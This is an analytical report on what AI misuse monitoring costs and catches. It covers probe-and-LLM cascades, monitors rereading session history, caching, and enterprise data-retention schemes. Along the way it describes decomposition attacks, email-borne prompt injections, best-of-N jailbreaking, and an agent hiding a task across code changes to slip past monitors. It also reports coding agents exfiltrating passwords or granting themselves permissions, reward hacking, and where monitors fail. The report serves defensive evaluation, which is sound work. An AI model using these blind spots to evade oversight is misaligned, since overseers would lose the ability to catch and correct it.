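The weighted error counts wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as missing an attack, because real attacks are rare and Google wants to leave ordinary users alone. The probe had a lower weighted error than Flash-Lite, the smallest of the language models, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Its weighted error was almost as low as Flash's, but it missed about twice as many of both the conversations that turned harmful and the attacks rewritten as stories.

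A more expensive monitor was not always better, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash, flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash but missed 16 percent of short attacks, and its weighted error was slightly higher. In cascades, Flash was the better second stage at every budget, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the prompts in between to the language model. Anthropic's production system has a single threshold, and its second stage reads everything above it. Google's method saves money on obvious attacks, but the language model can't correct the probe's mistakes on prompts with extreme scores. The saving is probably small because attacks are so rare in real traffic. Accuracy is the stronger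 argument for two thresholds, since sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse past a certain point.

In the best-known result, a cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is much too large to be due to chance, but the improvement in accuracy may be, because the error bars are wide and overlap.

If Flash is also the served model, a second copy that reads every prompt roughly doubles the cost of reading. A fiftieth of that added cost is an overhead of 2 percent on reading, and somewhat less on the whole bill, which also includes writing answers. The overhead would be higher if the served model took most of its input from a cache and the monitor did not. If the served model were more expensive than Flash, the same second stage would add a smaller percentage.

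The 2 percent figure is less certain because Google also describes a cascade that consults Flash on 8 percent of prompts. If those prompts were of average length, the cascade would cost about 8 percent as much as Flash alone, four times the published figure. Either the two figures are for different settings of the cascade, or the prompts sent to Flash were much shorter than average. The latter is quite possible, because the test set mixed short questions with prompts of more than 900,000 tokens. These figures all come from test sets, and the share of real Gemini traffic that a probe would escalate could differ.

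### Very long prompts

The 900,000-token prompts caused most of the problems. Google made them by surrounding a request with entire code repositories, which is close to what a coding agent reads in practice. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks in these prompts.

A probe that flags a prompt based on its highest token score raises more false alarms on long prompts, because with more tokens, a harmless one is more likely to score high by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

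The running-average probe that Anthropic tested in 2025 is a compromise between the two. In Google's tests, it missed 1.7 percent of long attacks but flagged 13.6 percent of long harmless prompts and 75 percent of harmless conversations about security. Google's researchers had set its threshold using short prompts, so a different threshold might have helped. Their own design takes a weighted average of each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

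False alarms on long prompts are especially expensive in a cascade, because having the second stage read one prompt of 900,000 tokens costs at least as much as having it read 90 prompts of 10,000 tokens. A first stage that escalated 1 percent of short prompts and 14 percent of long ones could escalate few prompts overall and still send a large share of all tokens to the expensive model. Escalation rates for agent traffic should therefore be shares of tokens, but most published rates are shares of exchanges.

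Google could also have trained an ordinary probe directly on long prompts. That worked about as well, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory and the software had to keep moving them in and out. A provider that has to train new probes for every new model would incur this training cost each time, and overhead figures don't include it.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, which compares Google's paper with Anthropic's from the same month, lists some other differences. Anthropic's probe uses activations from all layers of the model, while Google's uses activations from one. Anthropic checks the answer as well as the prompt. Anthropic looks for misuse related to weapons of mass destruction, while Google looks for cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from ordinary work. For these reasons, Google's higher error rates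 are not good evidence that its monitors are worse.

### Why a million-fold saving can be worth so little

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger saving than Google's ten-thousand-fold one. Its probes used about a millionth of the computation of the language models they were compared with. They were built to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Many such conversations are legitimate, so the task is broader than detecting misuse.

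The probes used one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. McKenzie and colleagues trained them on artificial conversations and tested them on six other collections, most of them written by people. Overall, the probes did about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But when each monitor could flag only 1 percent of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the probes were not good enough to act alone, and suggested using them as a first stage that flags many more conversations. The probes caught substantially more of the high-stakes conversations when they could flag 20 to 40 percent of the harmless ones.

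That recommendation uses up most of the saving. As with Anthropic's probe, the cost depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. If the probe escalates 20 percent of traffic to the language model, the cost falls at most fivefold, whether the probe is ten thousand or a million times cheaper than the language model. At an escalation rate of 5 percent, the total is 5.01 percent of the cost of running the language model on all traffic with the more expensive probe, and 5.0001 percent with the cheaper one. A provider would therefore gain far more by making the probe slightly more accurate than by making it much cheaper.

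McKenzie and colleagues also chose which conversations to escalate in a way that would not suit real traffic. They ranked all conversations by the probe's score and sent the ones nearest the middle to the language model. This worked in their tests because exactly half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the difficult cases were in the middle. In real traffic, where perhaps one conversation in a thousand is misuse, the middle of the ranking consists of unremarkable harmless conversations, and the difficult cases are near the top. A provider would have to escalate a different part of the ranking, and might not get the savings they measured.

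They found that adding as few as 32 labeled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used made the probe noticeably more accurate. With more of them, it became more accurate than the best language model, which had instructions but no training for the task. Labeling a few hundred conversations costs very little compared with running a 70-billion-parameter monitor on all traffic, but the provider needs to be able to look at its customers' conversations.

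### What it would cost to read everything

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argues for probes because it considers monitoring with a second language model slow and "prohibitively expensive" at scale. Its own probes detect reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. As an example of scale, Goodfire cites an Anthropic security-incident investigation that involved 481 million transcripts.

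The bill for reading that many transcripts depends mostly on how long they are. At 2,000 tokens each, Goodfire's low assumption, they contain 962 billion tokens. At public list prices, before any discount for batch work, the cost of reading them once would be:

| Average transcript | Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.10 per million | Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $96,200 | $3.8 million |
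| 100,000 tokens | $4.8 million | $192 million |

A company of Anthropic's size could afford the costs in the first column. Even $4.8 million is only 0.2 percent of the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and the company would pay less than list price. The costs in the second column would be much harder to afford, at least for long transcripts. Goodfire's objection is therefore convincing if the monitor must be a large model or must read everything several times, but much less convincing if the monitor is a small model that reads everything once. Staff time could be a tighter limit than computing. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would leave 481,000 for people to review.

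Reward hacking is also a poor fit for a cascade. Cascades make misuse monitoring cheap because misuse is rare, but Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of the runs it examined, across three open models and three tests of agents. Even a perfect first stage would escalate at least half of the traffic, so the second stage would cost at least half as much as reading everything.

### Monitoring as a product

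Some companies sell monitoring as a separate product, which gives a rough idea of its market price. Watcher Live, from the safety company Apollo Research, checks the actions of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex as they work and blocks those that could leak data, delete a code repository or bring down a live service. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the product adds 3 to 5 percent to the cost of running the agent, and a "Lite" version adds 1 to 3 percent.

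For an agent that runs on Claude Opus 5.5 at list price, this works out as follows:

| | Per million tokens the agent reads | Per million tokens it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Watcher Live | $0.12 to $0.20 | $0.60 to $1.00 |
| Watcher Live-Lite | $0.04 to $0.12 | $0.20 to $0.60 |

These are percentages of what the customer pays, unlike the similar figures from Anthropic and Google. For every $100 that Anthropic receives, it spends about $15 on serving, so an extra $3 to $5 would be 20 to 33 percent of the serving cost. If a provider ran the same monitor itself, and the monitor's markup were the same as the agent's, monitoring would add 3 to 5 percent to the provider's serving cost.

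The product also has a different purpose, which is to protect customers from their own agents. Those customers have good reason to cooperate with it. Someone misusing a model would not buy the product, so such products can't replace a provider's own monitoring.

Apollo Research reports that Watcher catches 93 percent of serious failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of harmless actions. Even at that rate, false alarms can add up, because an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session. If the true rate were 0.5 percent and the errors were independent, a session of 100 harmless actions would have a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If a false alarm only blocks an action, the agent can often try something else, but a provider that suspended accounts on the same evidence would need a much lower rate.

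A company can also run its own monitor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is free for commercial use, so the company pays only for computing and for the staff who write the policies. OpenAI warns that the model may still take too much time and computing to check all of a platform's content. For that reason, OpenAI first runs smaller classifiers to select which content its own version checks.

### The figures side by side

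Anthropic's 1 percent and the 2 percent implied by Google's tests are the most comparable figures, because both give the cost of monitoring with a probe followed by a language model as a share of the cost of serving. But Anthropic's figure is for a large served model and Google's is for a small one, which alone could explain the difference. In the table, "first stage only" marks figures that exclude the language model that follows the probe.

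| Source | What the monitor checks | Reported cost | Relative to what | Comparable with Anthropic's 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Claude.ai prompts and answers, for weapons | 23.7% | List price of using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Roughly |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Prompts and answers, for weapons | About 1% | Computing to serve Claude Opus 4 | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Content in some recent launches | Up to 16% | "Total compute", undefined | No |
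| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, January 2026, cascade | Test prompts, for cyberattacks | About 1/50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading every prompt | Roughly, as 2% of reading cost |
| The same, probe alone | Test prompts, for cyberattacks | Under 1/10,000 | A language model as monitor | No, first stage only |
| McKenzie and colleagues, 2025 | Test conversations, for high stakes | About 1/1,000,000 | A language model as monitor | No, first stage only |
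| Apollo Research, Watcher Live | Actions of coding agents | 3–5% | The customer's bill for the agent | No |
| Apollo Research, Watcher Live-Lite | Actions of coding agents | 1–3% | The customer's bill for the agent | No |

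## Why does reading a whole history cost more than reading one message?

A monitor that judges each message in the context of the whole session has to reread the earlier text at every check, so each check costs more than the last, whereas a monitor that judges each message by itself reads every token only once. By the end of a 200-step session, the monitor that rereads can have read 100 tokens for each token in the session. Prompt caching and less frequent checks greatly reduce this cost. The agent also has to reread its own history, so monitoring adds proportionally less to the session's cost than the token counts suggest.

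### What a monitor pays for

Pramod and colleagues, the Oxford researchers who built the test set of decomposition attacks, give a formula for the cost of monitoring one session:

cost = *p* × tokens read + *q* × *n* × tokens written

Here *p* is the price of reading a token, *q* is the price of writing one, and *n* is the number of verdicts the monitor writes at each check. Some monitors write several verdicts and average the scores, because a single score is noisy. Only the cost of writing is multiplied by *n*, since the monitor can read the text once and write several verdicts.

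The number of tokens read depends on how much the monitor sees at each check and how often it checks. Take a session of *N* messages with *m* tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads *N* × *m* tokens, so a session twice as long costs twice as much. A monitor that reads the whole conversation at every message reads *m* tokens at the first check, 2*m* at the second, and so on, which adds up to

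*m* × *N* × (*N* + 1) ÷ 2.

This grows with the square of *N*. A session twice as long costs about four times as much.

When messages are short, a monitor's writing can cost more than its reading. The main monitors in the Oxford tests wrote two or three sentences and a score, up to 200 tokens, and most did this five times per check, for a total of up to 1,000 tokens. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, writing 1,000 tokens costs as much as reading 5,000. A classifier that outputs only a score avoids nearly all of this cost, so the example below counts only reading unless noted.

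### A session of 200 steps

Suppose an agent works for 200 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, for a total of 200,000. The number of tokens the monitor reads depends on its schedule. The last column counts a cached token as a tenth of a token, Anthropic's usual rate, and ignores the extra charge for writing to the cache.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Tokens read per token served | The same, counting cached text at a tenth |
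|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 200,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole history, at every step | 20.1 million | 100.5 | 11 |
| The whole history, every 20 steps | 1.1 million | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| The latest message and the five before it | 1.2 million | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The latest message and a 2,000-token summary | 600,000 | 3 | 3 |

With a cache, the provider pays full price for each token only the first time the monitor reads it. Rereading everything at every step then costs as much as 2.2 million full-price tokens instead of 20.1 million. If cached tokens cost a fortieth of the full price, as they do on Anthropic's newest models, the figure would be about 700,000. But doubling the number of steps from 200 to 400 would still nearly quadruple the cost of the cached reread, from 2.2 million full-price tokens to 8.4 million.

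Actual savings may be smaller than the 89 percent in the example. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41 to 80 percent across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At those rates, the full reread would cost the same as 4 to 12 million full-price tokens.

Looking back only a few steps reduces the amount of text to read, but it works badly with a cache. A cache generally helps only when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, and the beginning of a sliding window changes at every step. In the example, rereading the whole history with a cache is cheaper than reading the last six messages without one until the session reaches about 100 steps.

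A running summary has a different hidden cost, because the monitor has to write it. If the monitor rewrites a 2,000-token summary at every step, it writes 400,000 tokens, which cost as much as reading 2 million. Including what the monitor reads, the total is equivalent to reading 2.6 million tokens, more than the cached reread of everything. Updating the summary every 20 steps is much cheaper. The monitor reads the old summary and 20 new messages ten times, or 220,000 tokens, and writes 20,000. This costs as much as reading 320,000 tokens, or 1.6 per token served. That is about the same as a cached reread every 20 steps, and it doesn't depend on a cache surviving between checks. However, the summary may leave out a detail that looked harmless at the time.

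### The agent rereads its history too

An agent also receives its whole history at every step, usually through a cache. If the agent in the example writes a fifth of the new tokens and users and tools supply the rest, serving the session costs as much as about 2.4 million input tokens. Reading accounts for 2.2 million of these.

A monitor might cost 2.5 percent as much per token as the served model, which is the ratio between the prices of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 for shorter prompts. If it reads each message once, it adds 0.2 percent to the bill. If it rereads everything at every step through its own cache, it adds 2.3 percent. Rereading adds 1.9 percent in a session of 50 steps and 2.4 percent in one of 400. The overhead stays roughly constant because the monitor's cost and the agent's cost both grow quadratically with the number of steps.

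This holds only if the monitor has its own cache. It can't use the agent's, because the saved numbers come from a different model, so the provider has to keep a second cache in memory for every active session. Without it, the overhead in the 200-step example rises from 2.3 to 21 percent.

Anthropic's caches also expire, after five minutes or an hour, and an agent may wait longer than that for a slow program to finish or for its user to reply. When both caches expire, the agent and the monitor both have to reread the history at full price, so the monitor's share of the cost barely changes. That share changes more if the monitor checks so rarely that only its cache expires while the agent keeps working. Even then, rereading the whole history at full price every 20 steps would add only about 1.2 percent, half as much as a cached reread at every step.

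A small monitor could read the whole history of a long session for a few percent of serving cost. A monitor a quarter as expensive as the served model would add about 23 percent to serving cost on the same schedule, even with a cache.

### What the extra reading catches

The Oxford benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents using tools such as email and web search. Some contain decomposition attacks, sometimes mixed with unrelated harmless requests. Others contain prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider has hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. Pramod and colleagues also included harmless transcripts and versions of the harmful ones in which the agent refuses partway through.

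The researchers recorded whether each monitor flagged an attack and whether its first flag came in time. A first flag is on time if it comes anywhere from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fake security email at message 14, commits to sending it to a company's employees at message 25, uses the passwords they send back, and emails the stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 is therefore on time.

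The results below are for monitors that run on Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, and flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition attacks caught | Flagged in time | Injections caught | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
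| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that another call picks from the whole conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the history clearly helps against both kinds of attack, but it also matters what the monitor is asked to rate. The harmless injection transcripts also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent ignores. A monitor that rates the intent of the whole conversation reacts to that instruction anyway, and it gave its highest score to 63 percent of these harmless transcripts. Having the monitor read the history but rate only the agent's latest action solves the problem. It also saves money, because the monitor runs only after the agent's messages, which are about half of all messages in the decomposition transcripts.

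A monitor that extracts quotes still needs one model call to read the whole history and copy out suspicious passages, and then a second call to score them. This method has the best timing on decomposition attacks, but it generates more text than the simpler monitors.

Transcripts in which the agent refused caused more trouble. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these transcripts, even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that rated the whole conversation usually flagged more than 80 percent. These flags aren't all wasted, since a provider may want to know about a user who attempts an attack, but each one takes up reviewers' time even though the agent refused.

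These results don't show whether the same monitors would work on a 200,000-token session. The decomposition transcripts without extra harmless requests have about 30 messages and average only about 1,400 tokens of model-written text. Rereading one at every message takes roughly 20,000 tokens, which costs a fraction of a cent with a small model. Finding a few related requests in a text more than a hundred times as long is harder, and giving a monitor more text may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

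The false-alarm limit is another reason for caution. When Pramod and colleagues tried a limit of 2 percent, no threshold met it for five of the six combinations of monitor and attack they checked on Gemma. Monitors that score from 1 to 10 often give many harmless transcripts the top score, and no threshold can separate those from the attacks. A provider could use such a monitor to choose sessions for a closer look, but its scores alone would hardly justify suspending accounts.

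### A small model with the history or a large one without it

If a provider can't afford to have a large model reread everything, it can use a smaller one. Pramod and colleagues tested models of 2 to 27 billion parameters from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, on decomposition attacks without extra harmless requests:

| Parameters | Caught from the current message | Caught from the whole conversation |
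|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 69% | 88% |
| 4 billion | 73% | 94% |
| 9 billion | 70% | 97% |
| 27 billion | 84% | 97% |

The smallest model reading the whole conversation caught slightly more attacks than the largest model reading one message. With a cache, the small model would also need much less computing. Without a cache, it would read each token about 16 times on average in a 30-message session, and its lower cost per token would not make up for the rereading.

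Small models did much worse on injections. When the models judged the agent's latest action with the whole conversation in view, the 2-billion-parameter model caught 46 percent, the 9-billion model 88 percent, and the 27-billion model nearly all. A provider concerned with both kinds of attack would therefore need a larger monitor than it would choose from the table alone.

Having the monitor reason at length was a poor use of money. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and measured AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one. With reasoning, Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens, and its AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many, and its AUC fell by 0.004 to 0.024. With one prompt, Qwen's output rose from 235 to 23,573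 tokens per transcript. At five times the price per input token, that output costs more than rereading the average transcript at every message, even without a cache.

These prompts came from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2025 study by Chen, Joshi and colleagues that also supplied the decomposed tasks for the Oxford benchmark. After each request, their monitor reads all the user's requests so far, estimates how likely the user is to have a harmful goal, and stops the session if the estimate passes a threshold. Pramod and colleagues report that, across ten models, small models with well-designed prompts outperformed reasoning models at a fraction of the cost.

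A monitor that reads only the user's requests processes far fewer tokens, because tool output and the agent's own text make up most of a typical agent session. If the user in the 200-step example made ten requests of 100 tokens each, rereading all the requests so far after each new one would take 5,500 tokens, or 0.03 tokens read per token served. But the monitor would have no record of what the agent did and could not detect an injection in a web page or an email.

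The two studies had different findings on which prompts work. Chen, Joshi and colleagues got their best results from small models whose prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the Oxford tests, Gemma gave the top score to more than 10 percent of harmless transcripts with each of the four prompts that included worked examples, so none of those prompts could meet the limit. The Oxford versions also read tool output and averaged five scores, which may explain part of the difference. Chen, Joshi and colleagues also measured performance differently, giving full credit for flagging an attack at the first request, before there was much evidence of one.

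### Checking often enough to stop an attack

The best Oxford monitor flagged only half of decomposition attacks at the right time, even with the threshold that gave the best timing on the test itself. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the share fell to 38 percent. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. At most 3 percent of attacks were first flagged after the attacker had succeeded.

Early flags can still be useful to a provider. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparations, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's credentials, two were on steps that were already harmful, and only one was plainly a mistake. Most providers would want a warning when an agent drafts a phishing email for a real attacker. But the evidence is weaker at that stage, and the same draft could be part of a company's security training.

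Checking less often makes a monitor more likely to miss the period in which a flag counts as on time. In the benchmark, that period has a median length of ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for injections. If a monitor rereads the history every 20 messages, and attacks are equally likely to start at any point between checks, a check falls within a ten-message period half the time and within a two-message period a tenth of the time. This schedule cuts the reading by a factor of 18 in the 200-step example, but most of the injections it flagged would already have succeeded.

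That may be acceptable if the aim is to suspend an account before it is used again. To prevent theft or damage, a provider would need to check at every step, or at least before every action it couldn't undo.

### How much history a monitor needs

For some kinds of harmful behavior, a monitor needs to read only the last few steps. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on sessions in which coding agents went beyond their instructions, for example by sending passwords to an outside server or giving themselves extra permissions. Language models wrote the sessions, basing them on 127 patterns of real incidents. The agents were at fault rather than their users, but a monitor looking for misuse by users faces a similar choice about how much to read.

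On 1,278 sessions, half of them harmful, they varied how many earlier steps the monitor saw:

| What the monitor saw | Harmful sessions caught | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| The current step | 58% | 0.51 seconds |
| The current step and three before it | 60% | 0.62 seconds |
| The current step and five before it | 62% | 0.71 seconds |
| The current step and all before it | 60% | 0.85 seconds |

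In tests by Felicia and colleagues, giving the monitor the full history added delay without any visible benefit. They conclude that a five-step lookback is best and that more history distracts the monitor, but the differences are too small to be sure of that. With about 640 harmful sessions, a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance.

This is consistent with the Oxford results. In *StepShield*, the agent breaks its instructions at one identifiable step, which a competent observer can usually recognize from the steps around it, whereas the evidence of a decomposition attack is spread over many steps. The *StepShield* sessions were also only 3 to 20 steps long, so the steps before any given one seldom amounted to much text. Among the harmful sessions it caught, the monitor raised the alarm within three steps of the violation in 71 percent of the shortest sessions but only 47 percent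 of the longest.

### What a cascade saves within a session

Felicia and colleagues also tested a cascade that first checked each step against 847 text patterns associated with security problems, which costs practically nothing. This first stage handled 74.2 percent of steps by itself and passed the rest to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The cascade therefore cost about 8 cents per 1,000 steps instead of 30 cents. The saving stayed between 73 and 75 percent when the share of harmful sessions varied from 1 to 20 percent.

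But the cascade was much less accurate than the model alone. On 216 sessions built from incident patterns the developers had not used before, the model alone caught 95 percent of the harmful sessions and flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones. The cascade caught 76 percent of the harmful sessions and flagged 44 percent of the harmless ones.

The cascade saves very little compared with the cost of its extra false alarms. A thousand harmless sessions of average length contain about 12,700 steps. Checking them would cost $3.81 with the model alone and $0.98 with the cascade, so the cascade saves $2.83 but wrongly flags about 390 more sessions. That saves less than a cent per additional false alarm, which is less than it would cost to have a reviewer open the transcript.

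The design explains much of this. The text patterns could flag a step without a check by the model, and they often matched ordinary code. In Anthropic's cascade, a flag from the first stage only triggers a second check. If Felicia and colleagues had done the same, the model could have removed most of the false alarms, but the escalation rate and the cost would have been higher. Their 74 percent saving therefore depended on letting the first stage make many of the decisions, which it did badly.

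Using a more expensive model didn't help much either. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per 1,000 steps, 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini, and caught 93 percent of harmful sessions with the same rate of false alarms. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, looked more promising. It cost 40 cents per 1,000 steps, caught 88 percent of harmful sessions, and flagged 0.9 percent of harmless ones. But the test included only 108 harmless sessions, so that rate represents one false alarm, compared with six for GPT-4.1-mini.

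### Probes are cheap only while the session is live

A probe largely avoids the cost of rereading during a live session. When the served model processes a new token, it uses numbers saved from all the earlier ones, so the activations that the probe reads can already reflect the whole history, and the probe has to score only the new tokens. It may still miss a slow build-up, as Google's probe for Gemini showed on conversations that gradually turned harmful.

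The price advantage disappears when a provider checks a stored transcript. The transcript contains only text, so unless the provider also saved the activations, it has to run the text through the model again to get them back.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with Qwen3Guard, a separate 4-billion-parameter safety classifier. During live use, the classifier needed about 760,000 times as much additional computing as their best probe for checking answers as the model wrote them. If the provider had to replay the text through the Qwen model, the probe would instead need about eight times as much computing as the classifier, because the Qwen model has eight times as many parameters. The provider could save part of that computing by stopping the replay at the layer the probe reads.

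The probes' accuracy gives little reason to pay for the replay they need. Guan and colleagues found that the classifier separated harmful from harmless complete answers slightly better than any of the probes, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.982 for the best probe. When the monitors scored answers as they were being written, the classifier caught 95 percent of harmful ones and raised false alarms on 5.8 percent of harmless ones. The probe with the best balance caught 91 percent and raised false alarms on 1.7 percent. That probe could still be the better choice if false alarms are expensive enough to justify the cost of the replay. The tests used single answers to two known jailbreaks, so they don't show how either monitor would do on long sessions or against attackers who adapt to it.

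Guan and colleagues also used replay on finished conversations from smaller models. They ran the conversations through the 32-billion-parameter model and replaced any answer that the probe flagged with a refusal. For a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost some of its safety training, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 50 percent to about 4 percent. But monitoring each token took more than twice as much computation as the smaller model needed to read it.

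Replaying the finished transcript of the 200-step session once through the served model would use 200,000 full-price tokens and cost about 8 percent as much as serving the session. A separate monitor at 2.5 percent of the served model's price could read it once for 0.2 percent of the serving cost.

A provider can save the activations, but they take up a lot of space. If one layer produces 5,000 numbers per token and each takes two bytes, that layer's activations for 200,000 tokens fill 2 gigabytes, while the text takes less than a megabyte. Saving only the probe's score for each token takes hardly any space and lets the provider look for suspicious patterns later. But those scores come from the probe that was running at the time, so if staff train a new probe for a newly discovered kind of attack, they have to run the old transcripts through the served model again to find earlier cases. A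 separate classifier that reads text can check the transcripts without the served model, if the provider still has them.

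## Who stores the history needed to link sessions and accounts, and who pays?

Large business customers increasingly store the history in their own cloud accounts and pay for it, while the AI provider supplies the software that searches it. Storing a month of text costs only about as much as having a small model read an hour of new traffic, so the cost of this kind of monitoring depends mostly on how often the monitor rereads old text. The disputes of 2026 were about who could see the data rather than what it cost to keep.

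### Why someone has to keep a record

Within a session, the monitor gets the history anyway, because the chat or agent resends the earlier text with every request. Last week's conversation isn't resent, so the monitor can't take it into account if the provider has deleted it.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

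Some kinds of misuse can be detected from a short history of requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and counting near-identical requests over the past hour might be enough to catch it. Stolen access keys are harder to spot. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time, so the monitor has to check for abnormal behavior over a longer period. The same outlet's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

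Many business customers had contracts that ruled out such comparisons. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and answers after processing a request. Its monitors can check each request as it arrives, but they carry nothing over to the next one. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information. That information can be much smaller than the full text, though.

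### Anthropic's 30-day rule

According to its safety roadmap, Anthropic finished an internal report in March 2026 on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. A new rule took effect on June 9. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and on later models of similar ability, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule affected organizations with zero data retention but not individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

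By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. If an automated system flags some of it, a small group of approved reviewers can open that text, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged text after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

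Many customers couldn't use the models even though they understood the security argument. A bank that gives another company custody of its data may have to notify its clients and change its contracts, and it may be bound by rules about who can see certain documents. InfoQ (2026) reported that some companies had chosen Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, because their data would stay with Amazon. To use Fable 5 there in June, they had to turn on a setting that let Amazon share their data with Anthropic, and Amazon told them that Anthropic also required human review. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because they would have exposed its private questions.

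In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called the rule "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. Any lost sales are therefore also a cost of cross-session monitoring, and could easily exceed the cost of storage, although Anthropic gives no estimate.

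### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal a suspension.

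The rollout began in September, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its developer documentation now refers to an appendix of that paper. Neither the August announcement nor the documentation on data controls gives the cost of running the system, a price for using it or how long a period it analyzes. The announcement also doesn't specify who pays for storage, but customers who keep the data in their own cloud accounts would normally pay the cloud company for it.

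In its documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own systems, which its staff don't review unless the law requires it. For at least two services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests under this arrangement, which suggests it doesn't keep everything.

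Keeping only flagged content saves money but weakens monitoring. If a provider kept only the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated in its live test, it would have about an eighteenth as much to store and reread. But if an attack is made up of innocuous requests, the first stage may flag none of them, leaving the provider with no history to link. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon says it will keep only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but all traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which come from another supplier.

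### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced its own way to leave the data with the customer. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 companies helped design the system, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A public beta opened on November 23.

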